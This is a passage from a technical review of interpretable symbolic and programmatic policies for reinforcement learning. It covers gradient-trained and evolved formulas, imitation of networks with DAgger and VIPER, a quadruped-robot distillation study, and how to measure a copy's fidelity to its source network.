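A last experiment shows that a short formula can be hard to interpret when its variables have no obvious meaning. The task was to build molecules symbol by symbol, with 45 possible symbols and 1,024 yes-or-no features that describe the molecule's structure. The average reward was 9.5 with formulas and 9.2 without them. One of the 45 formulas, for the logarithm of a probability, is s₆₉₇ − cos s₄₀₈ − cos s₆₂₁ − s₉₃₆ − s₁₃₁ − cos s₄₀₈. Every variable is 0 or 1, so each cosine is either 1 or 0.54. To interpret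 the formula, a chemist would have to look up what features 697, 408 and the rest represent.

### Training a formula by gradient

ESPL trains a formula in much the same way as one trains a network. Guo and colleagues begin with a network whose neurons compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients instead of tanh. Such a network is already a formula, only a monstrous one. To shorten it, they give every connection a probability p of staying in the network, and draw the connections at random during training. The expected number of connections is the sum of the p's, and the training objective includes the penalty

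max(Σp − l, 0)

where the limit l starts at the full number of connections and shrinks to a small target. Connections that contribute little to the return lose their probability and drop out. Further penalties keep divisors away from zero.

A simulator normally gives a reward but not how the reward would change with the action, so ESPL gets this gradient from a *critic*, a neural network that learns alongside the formula to estimate the return of an action in a given state. The critic's slope at the chosen action indicates whether a stronger or weaker push would be better, and ESPL adjusts the formula's constants accordingly. ESPL learns "from scratch" in that it has no source network to imitate, but it still uses a neural network during training. Guo and colleagues discard the critic at the end.

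When Guo and colleagues replaced the probabilities used to choose connections with a penalty on the size of the weights, as in LASSO, the walker's score fell from 309 to 7. The penalty shrinks the large weights that the policy needs as well as the weights it doesn't need.

ESPL's formulas have an average length of 12.9 per action, compared with 8.3 for deep symbolic policy. These counts understate the formulas' length. The pendulum policy, −(4.27s₁ + 0.62)(1.9s₂ + 0.42s₃), has a stated length of 7, which is correct only if coefficients and the multiplications that apply them to variables are left out. PySR would count at least 13 nodes. Deep symbolic policy's formula for the double pendulum has length 1, so it must be a single variable, perhaps with a coefficient, and it scores 98 per cent as much as the best network. The hopper's formulas average 24.6 per motor even on the lenient count,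 and one of them divides by an expression that contains an exponential of a product of two sums. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex.

In a second version of ESPL, a network generates the formula for each member of a family of tasks after seeing a few episodes. For cart-poles with different motors and pole lengths, it produced formulas of the form c₁θ + c₂ω, plus a negligible constant. Both coefficients tend to rise when the motor is weaker or the pole is longer, as an engineer would expect. Each formula takes four arithmetic operations per step, compared with about 184,000 for a network policy trained on the same family.

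### Evolving for return and simplicity together

Videau (2021) used GP without a source network to evolve formulas for ten tasks in *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l’Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, an internship report from the French research institute Inria. The program could select parents for both high return and low complexity using NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that favours formulas on or near the Pareto front. Simplicity would then affect which formulas reproduce, as well as which one the user picks at the end. Like Maes and colleagues, Videau treated the formulas as slot machines in a bandit problem, so that promising ones received more of the simulation time.

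He compared ordinary trees with *linear GP*, which writes a program as a list of instructions that read from and write to numbered memory slots. Unlike a tree, such a program can reuse an earlier result, and it can output several actions. The networks are the best of three algorithms from a public collection:

| Task | Tree GP | Linear GP | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
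| Acrobot | −83.2 | −81.0 | −83.0 |
| Mountain car | 99.3 | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| Pendulum | −154.4 | −164.7 | −154.7 |
| Double pendulum | 9,092 | 9,090 | 9,304 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 893 | 887 | 891 |
| Lunar lander | 288 | 262 | 269 |
| Bipedal walker | 269 | 257 | 299 |
| Bipedal walker, obstacle course | 9 | 11 | 247 |
| Hopper | 999 | 949 | 2,605 |

On the simpler tasks, evolved formulas did as well as networks. The best mountain-car tree used the program's protection against numerical overflow as an extra nonlinear function, so its score needs correcting. The best policy without this trick scored 97.6, still above the network. Shimooka and Fujimoto had earlier found the same kind of artefact with division by zero.

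On the legged robots, however, Videau found that evolution tended to produce policies that never take a step and only stand as steadily as they can. The hopper's score of 999 is about what a robot would get from staying upright for 1,000 steps at one point per step. A mutation that makes such a robot lean forward usually makes it fall, so selection removes early attempts to walk.

All the formulas had a complexity below 65, on a scale almost identical to that of Hein and colleagues, and most used fewer than half of the state variables. The lunar lander's main engine follows a rule that really can be read. With y for the height and ẏ for the vertical speed, the throttle is

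−0.37y − ẏ + 0.1 while y is above 0, and 0 after landing

and the engine fires when this is positive. At a height of 1 it fires if the craft falls faster than 0.27, and the permitted speed shrinks as the ground approaches. Videau also noticed a defect by reading the formula: the main engine ignores the tilt of the craft, so it can fire when it points the wrong way.

ESPL's formula for the same engine is (0.14 − 2.57ẏ)(0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5y)) − 1.44. It looks quite different from the previous formula but uses the same two variables. It also sets a limit on falling speed that tightens near the ground, from about 0.53 at a height of 1 to 0.22 at a height of 0.2. Two unrelated searches found the same rule, but a reader would notice it only in the previous formula.

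*Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the published successor by Videau, Leite and colleagues, reports competitive results, "in particular in the case of delayed rewards". Direct search suits delayed rewards because GP scores each formula once for the whole episode, so it makes no difference whether the reward arrives at every step or only at the end.

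### Graphs and memory

Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, evolved policies for the robots that Videau's trees had failed to control. They used linear GP and *Cartesian GP*, which stores a formula as a numbered row of nodes, each taking its inputs from earlier nodes or the state. Nodes that no output depends on have no effect, so mutations can change them without changing the policy until a later mutation connects them. On eight simulated robot tasks, the policies were competitive with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Wilson's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Methods*, mention one graph policy with a reward of 7,000, similar to PPO and SAC.

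In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies* (2024), the same group lists local optima and fragile solutions among the method's problems. They address these with *quality-diversity* search, which keeps the best policy for each kind of behaviour instead of only the best overall, so a robot that hobbles forward does not compete with one that stands still. Vacher's *MAPLE* (2025) returned to linear GP for robots with several continuous actions.

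The formulas described so far compute the action from the current state alone or, on the Industrial Benchmark, from a fixed list of past observations. *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) adds memory in the form of extra variables that change over time according to evolved differential equations. Another formula computes the action from these variables and the observations.

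Cart-pole with a sensor for the angle but none for the angular velocity shows what this makes possible. Let a memory variable m follow the equation

rate of change of m = 10(θ − m)

so that m trails behind the angle. When the angle grows steadily at speed ω, the gap θ − m settles at ω/10, and 10(θ − m) can stand in for the missing ω. The policy 3θ + ω becomes 3θ + 10(θ − m). A formula without memory can't do this, since a pole that leans two degrees and is falling looks the same to it as one that leans two degrees and is rising.

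de Vries and colleagues compared such policies with neural differential equations, which are networks with the same kind of memory, and found similar performance across a range of control tasks. Memory helped on tasks where formulas without it fell short. It also makes a policy harder to simulate by hand, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

### Fourteen games and an argument against imitation

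Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case against starting from a network in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*. They object to "decompiling" a network into a program because imitation can succeed only if the programming language is rich enough to reproduce what the network does. Their own language is deliberately limited. It has distances, directions, comparisons, "if", and the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction, but only one numerical constant, 2.5. Such a language may be unable to reproduce a network's finely graded behaviour closely, even when it can express a good policy of a different kind.

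They do not use GP either, because in many of their games a whole population of random programs may get no reward, so selection cannot rank them, and because GP programs tend to fill up with useless code. Their search goes through programs from shortest to longest, skips forms that a person has marked as redundant, and tests the rest in the game. In a second method, *agentic sketching*, a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5) writes a program with a gap, which the search then fills.

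Gumin and colleagues tried both on 14 games, from mowing a lawn to football, with 20 minutes per game. For comparison they trained networks with PPO for 100 million frames per game. A policy's score is its worst result over 5 to 50 random levels. Some of the scores were:

| Game | Search | Agentic sketching | PPO, worst level | PPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ButtonCats | 21 | 24 | 157 | 172 |
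| Chase | 6 | 8 | 35 | 62 |
| Lawnmower | 57 | 60 | 66 | 91 |
| Dodgeball | 12 | 9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Pathfinding | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| MouseCats | 1,088 | 1,572 | 595 | 3,031 |

Agentic sketching beat PPO on ten of the 14 games, lost on the first three in the table, and tied on football. PPO still has the higher average when the games' scores are put on a common scale, mostly because of its huge leads in ButtonCats and Chase. In ButtonCats, the programs and the network both circle a button and press it repeatedly, but the programs' language does not let them press it as fast. In dodgeball, a character earns no reward until it picks up a ball, throws it and hits a moving target, which PPO's random early attempts almost never achieved.

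Scoring by the worst level favours the programs, because Gumin and colleagues selected them by that score, while PPO trains for average reward. The MouseCats network averages 3,031 but scores terribly on one level. Without the programs' averages, it is impossible to tell which policy a game designer would prefer.

The pathfinding program is a good example of what a designer gets in return. It goes straight to the goal if the way is clear. Otherwise it takes the direction that maximises the product of three quantities: the free distance ahead, how well the direction points to the goal, and how well it fits a detour around one side. A designer can work out from this rule where the program will fail. A wide dead end has long free distances that lead nowhere, and Gumin and colleagues report that the program may get stuck in such places.

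The study's argument against imitation is stronger in theory than in evidence, because the study includes no program derived from the PPO networks and no GP run. Its point about languages with limited expressive power is also much weaker when formulas may contain arbitrary constants and a dozen operators, as in most work on symbolic policies.

### What the search costs, and what the formula is about

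Direct search avoids the errors of copying but needs many trials. Deep symbolic policy used 2 million episodes for each task with one action and 400,000 for each of the others, not counting the tuning of constants. A cart-pole episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds at the usual 50 steps per second, so 2 million full episodes on a real cart would take about 15 months of continuous running. ESPL used 500 episodes, which would take less than three hours. Guo and colleagues say ESPL needs thousands of times fewer episodes, which is true for the tasks with one action, but for the other three the factor is between about 130 and 400. The formulas fitted to recorded actions needed 1,000 episodes, but that figure presumably leaves out the training of the network that supplied the actions.

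In the games, exhaustive search tested an average of 2 million programs per game. If each test lasted the full minute, the search used about 7 billion frames, roughly 70 times as many as PPO. It still finished in 20 minutes on a laptop, while PPO took 140 minutes on average, because short programs and a simple simulator run fast. So the number of trials is an obstacle only where there is no fast simulator or world model to search on.

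As with GPRL, a formula found this way does not explain any network. On cart-pole, the formula 17.17θ + 1.2ω scores 1,000, as do all seven networks in Guo and colleagues' comparison. The formula ignores the cart's position, so it will do nothing to stop the cart from drifting off the end of the track. We cannot tell from the identical scores whether any of the seven networks would brake there.

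## 2024: copying walking-robot controllers, and the problem of drift

Anyone who wants a formula that explains a particular network still has to imitate that network. Imitation did poorly in the 2018 and 2021 comparisons on all but the simplest tasks, but in both, the formulas had learned only from episodes that the network controlled. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) copied the networks that control a simulated four-legged robot, and let each copy share control during its training. Copies made of decision trees walked as well as the networks, but evolved formulas took only a couple of strides.

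### How small errors grow

Suppose a network keeps the pole of a cart-pole within two degrees of upright, and behaviour cloning fits an imitator to recordings of the network. The imitator once pushes a little too weakly, and the pole leans three degrees. The network could have recovered from this, but the recordings don't show how because its pole never leaned that far. Without an example of this state in its training data, the imitator may push wrongly again and make the pole lean further.

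Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for this drift. Let ε be the share of the source's states in which the imitator picks a different action, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then behaviour cloning guarantees only that

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the source + T²ε

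The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and another because that mistake can keep causing losses for the rest of the episode. With 500 steps and one error in 1,000 states, the bound allows a loss of 250 steps. With one error in 100, it allows a loss of 2,500 steps, which is longer than the episode, so it guarantees nothing. The earlier estimate that a formula with one error in 100 makes about five wrong pushes in 500 steps holds only while the formula stays among the states on which its agreement was measured.

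Some problems really are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence, each time from the previous output, and makes on average

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes. The formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which each depends on the one before, and the program gets the link wrong with probability ε. After one mistake its own wrong output becomes its next input, and every prediction is wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. For ε = 0.001 this gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 92 in 500, so a sequence five times as long has about twenty times as many. If someone corrected the previous output at every step, the program would average only 0.1 and 0.5 mistakes.

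### Dataset aggregation

DAgger lets the imitator make its mistakes during training and records what the source would have done instead:

1. The source network controls the system. The program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program fits an imitator to these records.
3. The imitator controls the system. For every state it reaches, the program records the action the network would have taken there.
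4. The program adds the new records to the old ones and fits the next imitator to all of them.
5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, the program keeps the imitator that does best on a validation test.

The source can take some of the actions in early rounds, because the first imitators may spend most of their time in states that a better imitator would never reach.

For DAgger the bound becomes

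cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the source + uTε + a term that does not grow with T

Here ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen form achieves on the states gathered in all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the source takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, then 500 steps and an error of 0.001 give a loss of 2.5 plus the last term, instead of 250.

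These improvements don't automatically carry over to evolved formulas, because the proof assumes a fitting method guaranteed to do almost as well, over all the rounds, as the best single policy in hindsight. Linear regression can meet that condition, but GP has no such guarantee. DAgger also can't reduce ε below what the form of the policy permits, so if no formula of the allowed length imitates the network well, more data will not help. Finally, DAgger requires letting half-trained imitators run the system, which turbine operators could do only on a world model.

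In practice DAgger helps a lot. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to copy how a human steered a kart in a racing game, using the pixels of a shrunken screen image as input. Under behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human brought no improvement, because they were all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck right against an obstacle, because the planning program it copied always jumped from further away and so never faced that situation. Kohler and colleagues also found that DAgger beat behaviour cloning when they copied networks into simple policies.

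### Trees that weigh mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every wrong action equally. In cart-pole, as Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, pointed out, one wrong push can forfeit all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. Their method, VIPER, copies a network into a decision tree and gives each state the weight

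return expected from the network's action − return expected from the worst action

VIPER follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it samples the training states in proportion to their weights. The weights depend on the network's own estimates of how good each action is, so a state in which every action is about equally good gets little weight.

Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why weights are needed. A large reward lies behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. The best policy walks left and turns at the door. A policy that always walks left differs from it only at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere.

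The weights made the trees much smaller. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes and plain DAgger needed 7,967. On a version of cart-pole, a tree with a single test was enough. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree performs poorly when it approximates the source poorly, a limit that no weighting removes.

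Bastani and colleagues also copied the controller of a simulated legged runner, the half-cheetah, into a decision tree. The tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, so a copy of a walking robot's controller can work. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. They wanted trees that computers could check. For a simplified Pong, a checking program found a case in which a 31-node tree loses. They added one test to the tree and then proved that it never loses. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, so it doesn't show whether the network can lose.

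### Programs for a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copied networks into short programs. A person first writes a *sketch*, which fixes the general shape of the program. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed PID controllers and "if" conditions that switch between them. The method starts from a program that resembles the network and earns a high reward, then improves it with a loop like DAgger's. In each round, the program drives a lap and the network supplies the action it would have taken at each point. A local search then tries programs of similar structure, tunes their constants and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. The loop stops when the reward no longer improves.

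Verma and colleagues left out one ingredient at a time and allowed 12 hours for each search. The average lap times, in minutes and seconds, were:

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Source network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program, no network to imitate | 2:07 | none finished |
| Program, states from the network's laps only | none finished | none finished |
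| Program, no sketch | none finished | none finished |

The fourth row clearly shows drift. With the same network, sketch and search, no program completed a lap unless the training data included the programs' own mistakes. Training without those mistakes did worse than using no network at all, at least on the easier track. The last row shows how much the method depends on the person who wrote the sketch.

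The programs were slower than the network, but they finished every run on four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed every time. The steering program for the harder track uses one of the 29 sensors, which measures the car's distance from the middle of the track. It steers based on that distance's current value, recent sum and change.

On mountain car, the best program scored −108, compared with −85 for the network. The printed program accelerates left if the position is below 0.25 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and accelerates right otherwise. In the valley, this pushes against the car's motion and would keep it there, so one of the comparisons is presumably misprinted. Changing "above 0.0035" to "below 0.0035" gives the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of travel, except that the program always pushes right near the flag. Because the program is only two lines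 long, a reader can catch such an error, which would hardly be possible in a list of network weights.

### Four gaits and ten minutes of data

Acero and Li worked with a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial robot with a hip, a thigh and a calf joint in each leg. The policy sets a target angle for each of the twelve joints fifty times a second, and PD controllers move the joints to those angles. Acero and Li trained one network for each of four gaits (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding), with 205 hours of simulated experience per network. The reward was based on a *reward machine*, a set of phases the gait has to pass through, and the policy could observe the current phase.

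Plain DAgger produced unstable gaits. Acero and Li thought many more episodes might fix this but would be impractical. Instead, they gradually shifted control from the network to the imitator. The network chose every action in the first four episodes, every second action in the next four, then every third, and so on, until it chose only every eighth in the last two of the 30 episodes. The imitator chose the rest. The program recorded the action the network would take in every state and refitted the imitator after each episode. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, giving ten minutes of data per gait.

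They compared three kinds of imitator. *Boosted trees* add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. *Explainable boosting machines* are additive models, which learn one curve for each input and a table for some pairs of inputs, and add the results. The third kind were formulas that PySR evolved. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the network's actions that the imitator reproduces, on records held back from training:

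| Imitator | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Additive models | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Evolved formulas | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The gap between an R² of 0.68 and one of 0.98 is wider than it looks. The typical error is about 56 per cent of the typical variation in the action at 0.68, and about 15 per cent at 0.98.

The boosted trees and the additive models could keep the robot walking unaided for whole test episodes. The boosted trees earned over 10 per cent more reward than the network in walking, and both kinds of model earned 2 to 7 per cent more in the other gaits. On their own, the formulas could not keep up any gait for more than a couple of cycles. When the network chose every second action, they earned up to 12 per cent more than the network alone. Their reward fell quickly once the network acted less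 often than every sixth control step in walking and trotting, or every fourth in pacing and bounding. At 50 control steps a second, they could go about a tenth of a second without a correction.

### Why the formulas fell

During training, the network chose at least every eighth action, so none of the three kinds of imitator had yet controlled the robot alone. The trees and additive models still coped, so the alternation scheme can't fully explain why the formulas struggled. Most of the trouble came from the formulas' poor fit, and drift then made it worse.

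The policy also observes its own previous actions, which probably made the drift even worse. For most joints, these actions were the most important input to the boosted trees. An imitator with large errors therefore feeds those errors into its next decision, like the program that predicts a sequence from its own last output. Whenever the network acts, it corrects both the robot's posture and this input.

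Acero and Li suggest that a longer search might have improved the fit. They ran PySR for only 20 iterations per fit because longer searches took too long, and they left most other settings at their defaults, which they considered robust. If each of the twelve joints needs its own formula after each of 30 episodes, one gait takes 360 searches. The number of searches is a practical objection to combining GP with DAgger, which requires a new fit in every round.

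The complexity limit of 90 may have mattered as much. The robot's twelve joint positions, twelve joint velocities and twelve previous actions make 36 inputs, before counting the phase, the commands and the heights of the feet. If each operator, constant and variable counts as 1, as it does by default in PySR, a weighted sum can include at most 22 inputs within the limit, so no permitted formula could give every input its own weight. The additive models had a separate curve for each input.

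The operators may also have been a poor match for walking. Acero and Li tried several sets, and the best consisted of addition, subtraction, multiplication, square, cube, sine and tanh. A gait consists of phases, and a decision tree can test which phase the robot is in, but none of these operators switches cleanly between cases.

The additive models reproduced over 95 per cent of the variation using only sums of one-input curves and two-input tables, so complex interactions among many inputs can't explain the formulas' poor accuracy. A formula of that form could be accurate, but it would need far more than 90 parts. Acero and Li did not vary the length of the search and the size limit separately, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. Ordinary linear regression on all the inputs would have been a simple check. If it had beaten the evolved formulas, the problem would have been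 the search or the size limit, rather than the use of a formula.

The twelve formulas would not have been readable even if they had fit better, because at up to 90 parts each they could total more than a thousand parts. Acero and Li did not analyse them. They interpreted the other two kinds of copy by ranking the inputs by importance, and the rankings differed. Both kinds had imitated the same networks closely, so at least one of the rankings reflects the form of the copy more than the network it imitates.

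### A fixed library in place of evolution

GP has to find a formula's form and its constants together. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) avoided searching for the form by starting with every product of up to three state variables. They fitted a coefficient to each product by linear regression, dropped the terms with small coefficients and refitted the rest. They did this for 20 random samples of the data and averaged the coefficients.

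They also dealt with drift differently, by running the network on a learned world model, adding random noise to the states it visited, and recording the network's action in each altered state. The records therefore include states near the network's usual path, without a half-trained imitator ever having to take control.

This method worked on cart-pole swing-up, where every imitation by Hein had failed. The copy has at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters, and its median return over 15 starts was within about 1 per cent of the network's. In a second trial, Zolman and colleagues copied a network that had become unstable near the upright position after too much training. The copy was stable, and its median return was about 20 per cent better. As with the evolved features of 2020, a smooth copy can leave out the network's faults, which improves control but means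 the copy represents the network less accurately. The method also worked for a simulated swimmer with two driven joints.

It failed on a cylinder in a stream of fluid, where the policy rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. The network cut the drag by 8.7 per cent, but the copy cut it by only 3.7 per cent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and full rotation in the other. The copy, a cubic polynomial, can only change gradually, so it rotates the cylinder too weakly over a wide range of states. GP can avoid this problem if its operators include division or "if". The choice of library can also hurt in other ways. Bakker and Mohammad (2025), in *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, copied a pendulum network accurately with a standard library, but a library chosen to suit the chip of a tiny flapping-wing drone could not capture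 the task.

Zolman and colleagues call the swing-up copy significantly more interpretable than the network, and it is certainly smaller. But their method did not produce sparse policies, despite being named for *sparse* identification. With all 55 terms, the polynomial would be an expression tree of 389 nodes, almost four times the limit Hein and colleagues set for GP. Its length may partly explain why it succeeded where GP had failed.

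The approach also does not scale to a walking robot. Five inputs give 55 products of up to three variables, but 36 inputs give 9,138, or about 110,000 across twelve joints. Zolman and colleagues name this growth as a main obstacle to using their method directly on systems with many variables. GP can in principle pick out the few inputs that matter, but its search failed to do so on the A1.

### Many joints since 2024

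Other work gives reasons to doubt that the problem lies in using formulas, but it does not show that imitation works. The evolved graphs of Nadizar and colleagues (2024) controlled simulated legged robots competitively, but they were selected for reward. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) comes closest to Acero and Li's setting. A language model proposes programs, a numerical optimiser tunes their constants, and the programs are scored by reward. One task was to make a simulated A1 walk backwards. The study used no source network, so it is evidence about whether a program can move such a robot, but not about whether one can reproduce a given network's gait.

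*Kozax* (2025), which presents a fast GP library, argues for the same change of approach because a formula distilled with PySR depends heavily on the quality of its source, and the copying may lose information. The library's control test is the acrobot, which has a single driven joint, so it does not address the problem of controlling twelve joints.

For systems with many outputs, *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still copies a neural network, one that manages a mobile phone network. It derives a separate expression for each output because a joint search would have too many combinations to try. A further module then corrects actions that violate constraints between the outputs. A walking robot would need much faster corrections because it must coordinate its joints fifty times a second.

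*A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes only part of the controller explicit. Eight artificial neurons in a fixed, symmetrical layout produce the rhythm of the gait. A learned policy adjusts six physically meaningful quantities, and a second network turns the rhythm and these quantities into joint angles. An engineer can watch the six quantities while the robot walks, but the policy that sets them is still a neural network. The controller ran five gaits on a real Unitree Go2, a robot similar to the A1.

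## Up to 2026: whether the formula decides as the network did

Acero and Li measured how closely their formulas followed the networks' actions, which few other studies of symbolic policies do. Most judge the formula by its return, which may be enough if the formula will replace the network, but not if it is meant to explain the network.

### Measuring agreement

For discrete actions, fidelity is the share of test states in which the formula and the source network choose the same action. Continuous actions hardly ever match exactly, so researchers measure how far apart they are. The mean absolute error gives the average difference in the units of the action. Acero and Li used R²:

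R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between formula and network) / (sum of squared differences between the network's actions and their average)

A formula that always outputs the network's average action has an R² of 0, and a perfect copy has an R² of 1. An error of 0.02 newtons is negligible if the network's pushes range over ten newtons, but if the pushes vary by only 0.02 newtons, the copy has failed.

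All these measures depend on which states are tested. For example, a mountain-car network might always accelerate in the direction of travel, and to the right when the car is at rest. A formula might do the same at speeds above 0.014 but coast at lower speeds. Velocities range from −0.07 to 0.07, so on an evenly spaced grid of states the two disagree in a fifth of cases, and the fidelity is 80 per cent. But in Gymnasium the car always starts at rest between positions −0.6 and −0.4. If it coasts from there, it rolls back and forth through the bottom of the valley at a speed of at most about 0.011, so the formula never accelerates. Its fidelity in the states it reaches is therefore zero, and its return is −200, the worst possible. On the network's own episodes, the formula's fidelity is between zero and 80 per cent, because the car is slow during its first swing and whenever it turns round.

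Each figure measures agreement over a different set of states. The grid covers the whole range, including some states that no car would reach. The network's episodes cover its normal operation. The formula's episodes show whether it still acts like the network once it is in control, which matters because of drift.

### Ten disagreements in an episode

Suppose a formula agrees with its network in 95 per cent of states, and the disagreements are independent of each other. In a 200-step episode, the expected number of disagreements is ten, and the chance of none is 0.95 to the power 200, or about 0.00004. For an even chance of no disagreements, the formula would need to agree with the network in about 99.65 per cent of states. Real disagreements are not independent but cluster in certain regions of the state space, so one episode may have none and the next may have thirty.

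A formula can choose different actions from the network and still earn the same or nearly the same return. If the formula coasts for a few steps where the network would have accelerated, the car may reach the flag at the same step or a little later. Similarly, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left may take exactly as long as one that passes it on the right, even though the two steer in opposite directions as they approach it.

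Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure between return and agreement. They started both policies from the same states and compared their returns state by state. Suppose the network earns −100 from one state and −160 from another, while the copy earns −160 and −100. Both average −130, but their returns differ by 60 in each case. The measure is the root mean squared difference divided by the copy's largest absolute return, here 60/160, or 0.375.

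One study used behaviour cloning to copy a mountain-car network with 1,419 parameters into decision trees two to nine levels deep. It did not include formulas, but it is one of the few to report performance and fidelity separately. On a grid of 10,000 states, the trees chose the network's action more often with every added level. But the difference in returns, measured from 400 starting states, grew slightly. Trees of seven or more levels matched or slightly exceeded the network's average return.

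One measure of fidelity improved while the other got a little worse. Part of the reason may be that the second measure counts any difference from the network's return as an error, even when the tree reaches the flag sooner. A tree could outperform this network, which averaged −154, well short of the usual standard of −110.

Dahlin and colleagues also tried *soft* trees, in which each test weighs all the inputs together and gives a probability for each branch. The trees' agreement with the network peaked at five levels and then fell, apparently because deeper trees overfitted the recorded actions.

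### Rudin's argument and a reply

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against using one model to explain another. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the original, so an explanation that people use alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent. A user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation or the model.

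Rudin adds that even a near-perfect copy can mislead, because it may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, she says, and a copy could still predict its scores well from race. She suggests calling such copies summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

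The same can happen with a controller. Suppose that whenever a network balances a pole, the cart's velocity stays roughly proportional to the pole's angular velocity. A formula could then use the cart's velocity where the network uses the angular velocity, and still match nearly every recorded action. An engineer reading the formula would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the pole's angular velocity. If someone knocked the pole without moving the cart, the formula and the network would react differently.

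This argument is much weaker when the formula replaces the network. No black box remains in use, and the formula describes the controller exactly because it is the controller. Rudin herself accepts that uninterpretable models can help during development, for instance by showing what level of performance is possible, and a source network that is never deployed has a similar role. According to *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), people often prefer to deploy a simpler, more interpretable policy in mission-critical settings, even if it performs less well.

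Rudin has also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this rule. Under it, a readable formula that controls as well as its source network would be a reason not to deploy the network.

The reply does not help when the network remains the controller. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to copy an agent into a decision tree, and explains the agent's behaviour from the tree. Wherever the tree and the agent choose different actions, the explanation describes a decision the agent did not make. Similarly, investigators who want to know why a network crashed a vehicle cannot find out from a formula that would have avoided the crash.

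If a network has run a plant safely for a year, that record is evidence of the replacement formula's safety only to the extent that the two act alike. An operator who switches to a formula of low or unknown fidelity therefore has to test it like any new controller.

### Making agreement part of the goal

Methods that aim for high return can produce policies that disagree with the network where disagreement does not affect the return. VIPER's trees, for example, can choose any action when all actions are equally good. This is sensible for control, but it makes the trees worse explanations of the network's decisions. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, found that VIPER's success rate at explaining a network's decisions fell to about 40 per cent on one battle task in the video game StarCraft II.

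Their remedy, FIPE, puts fidelity into the reward:

return − η × (network's probability for the action − copy's probability)²

The number η sets how heavily the copy is penalized for disagreeing with the network. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.9, the copy gives it 0.6 and η is 100, the copy loses 9 points. Liu and colleagues report that FIPE beat the other methods in both performance and consistency on three StarCraft II tasks. They also concede that matching outputs don't prove that two systems work the same way internally. Penalizing different actions therefore can't settle Rudin's point about inputs.

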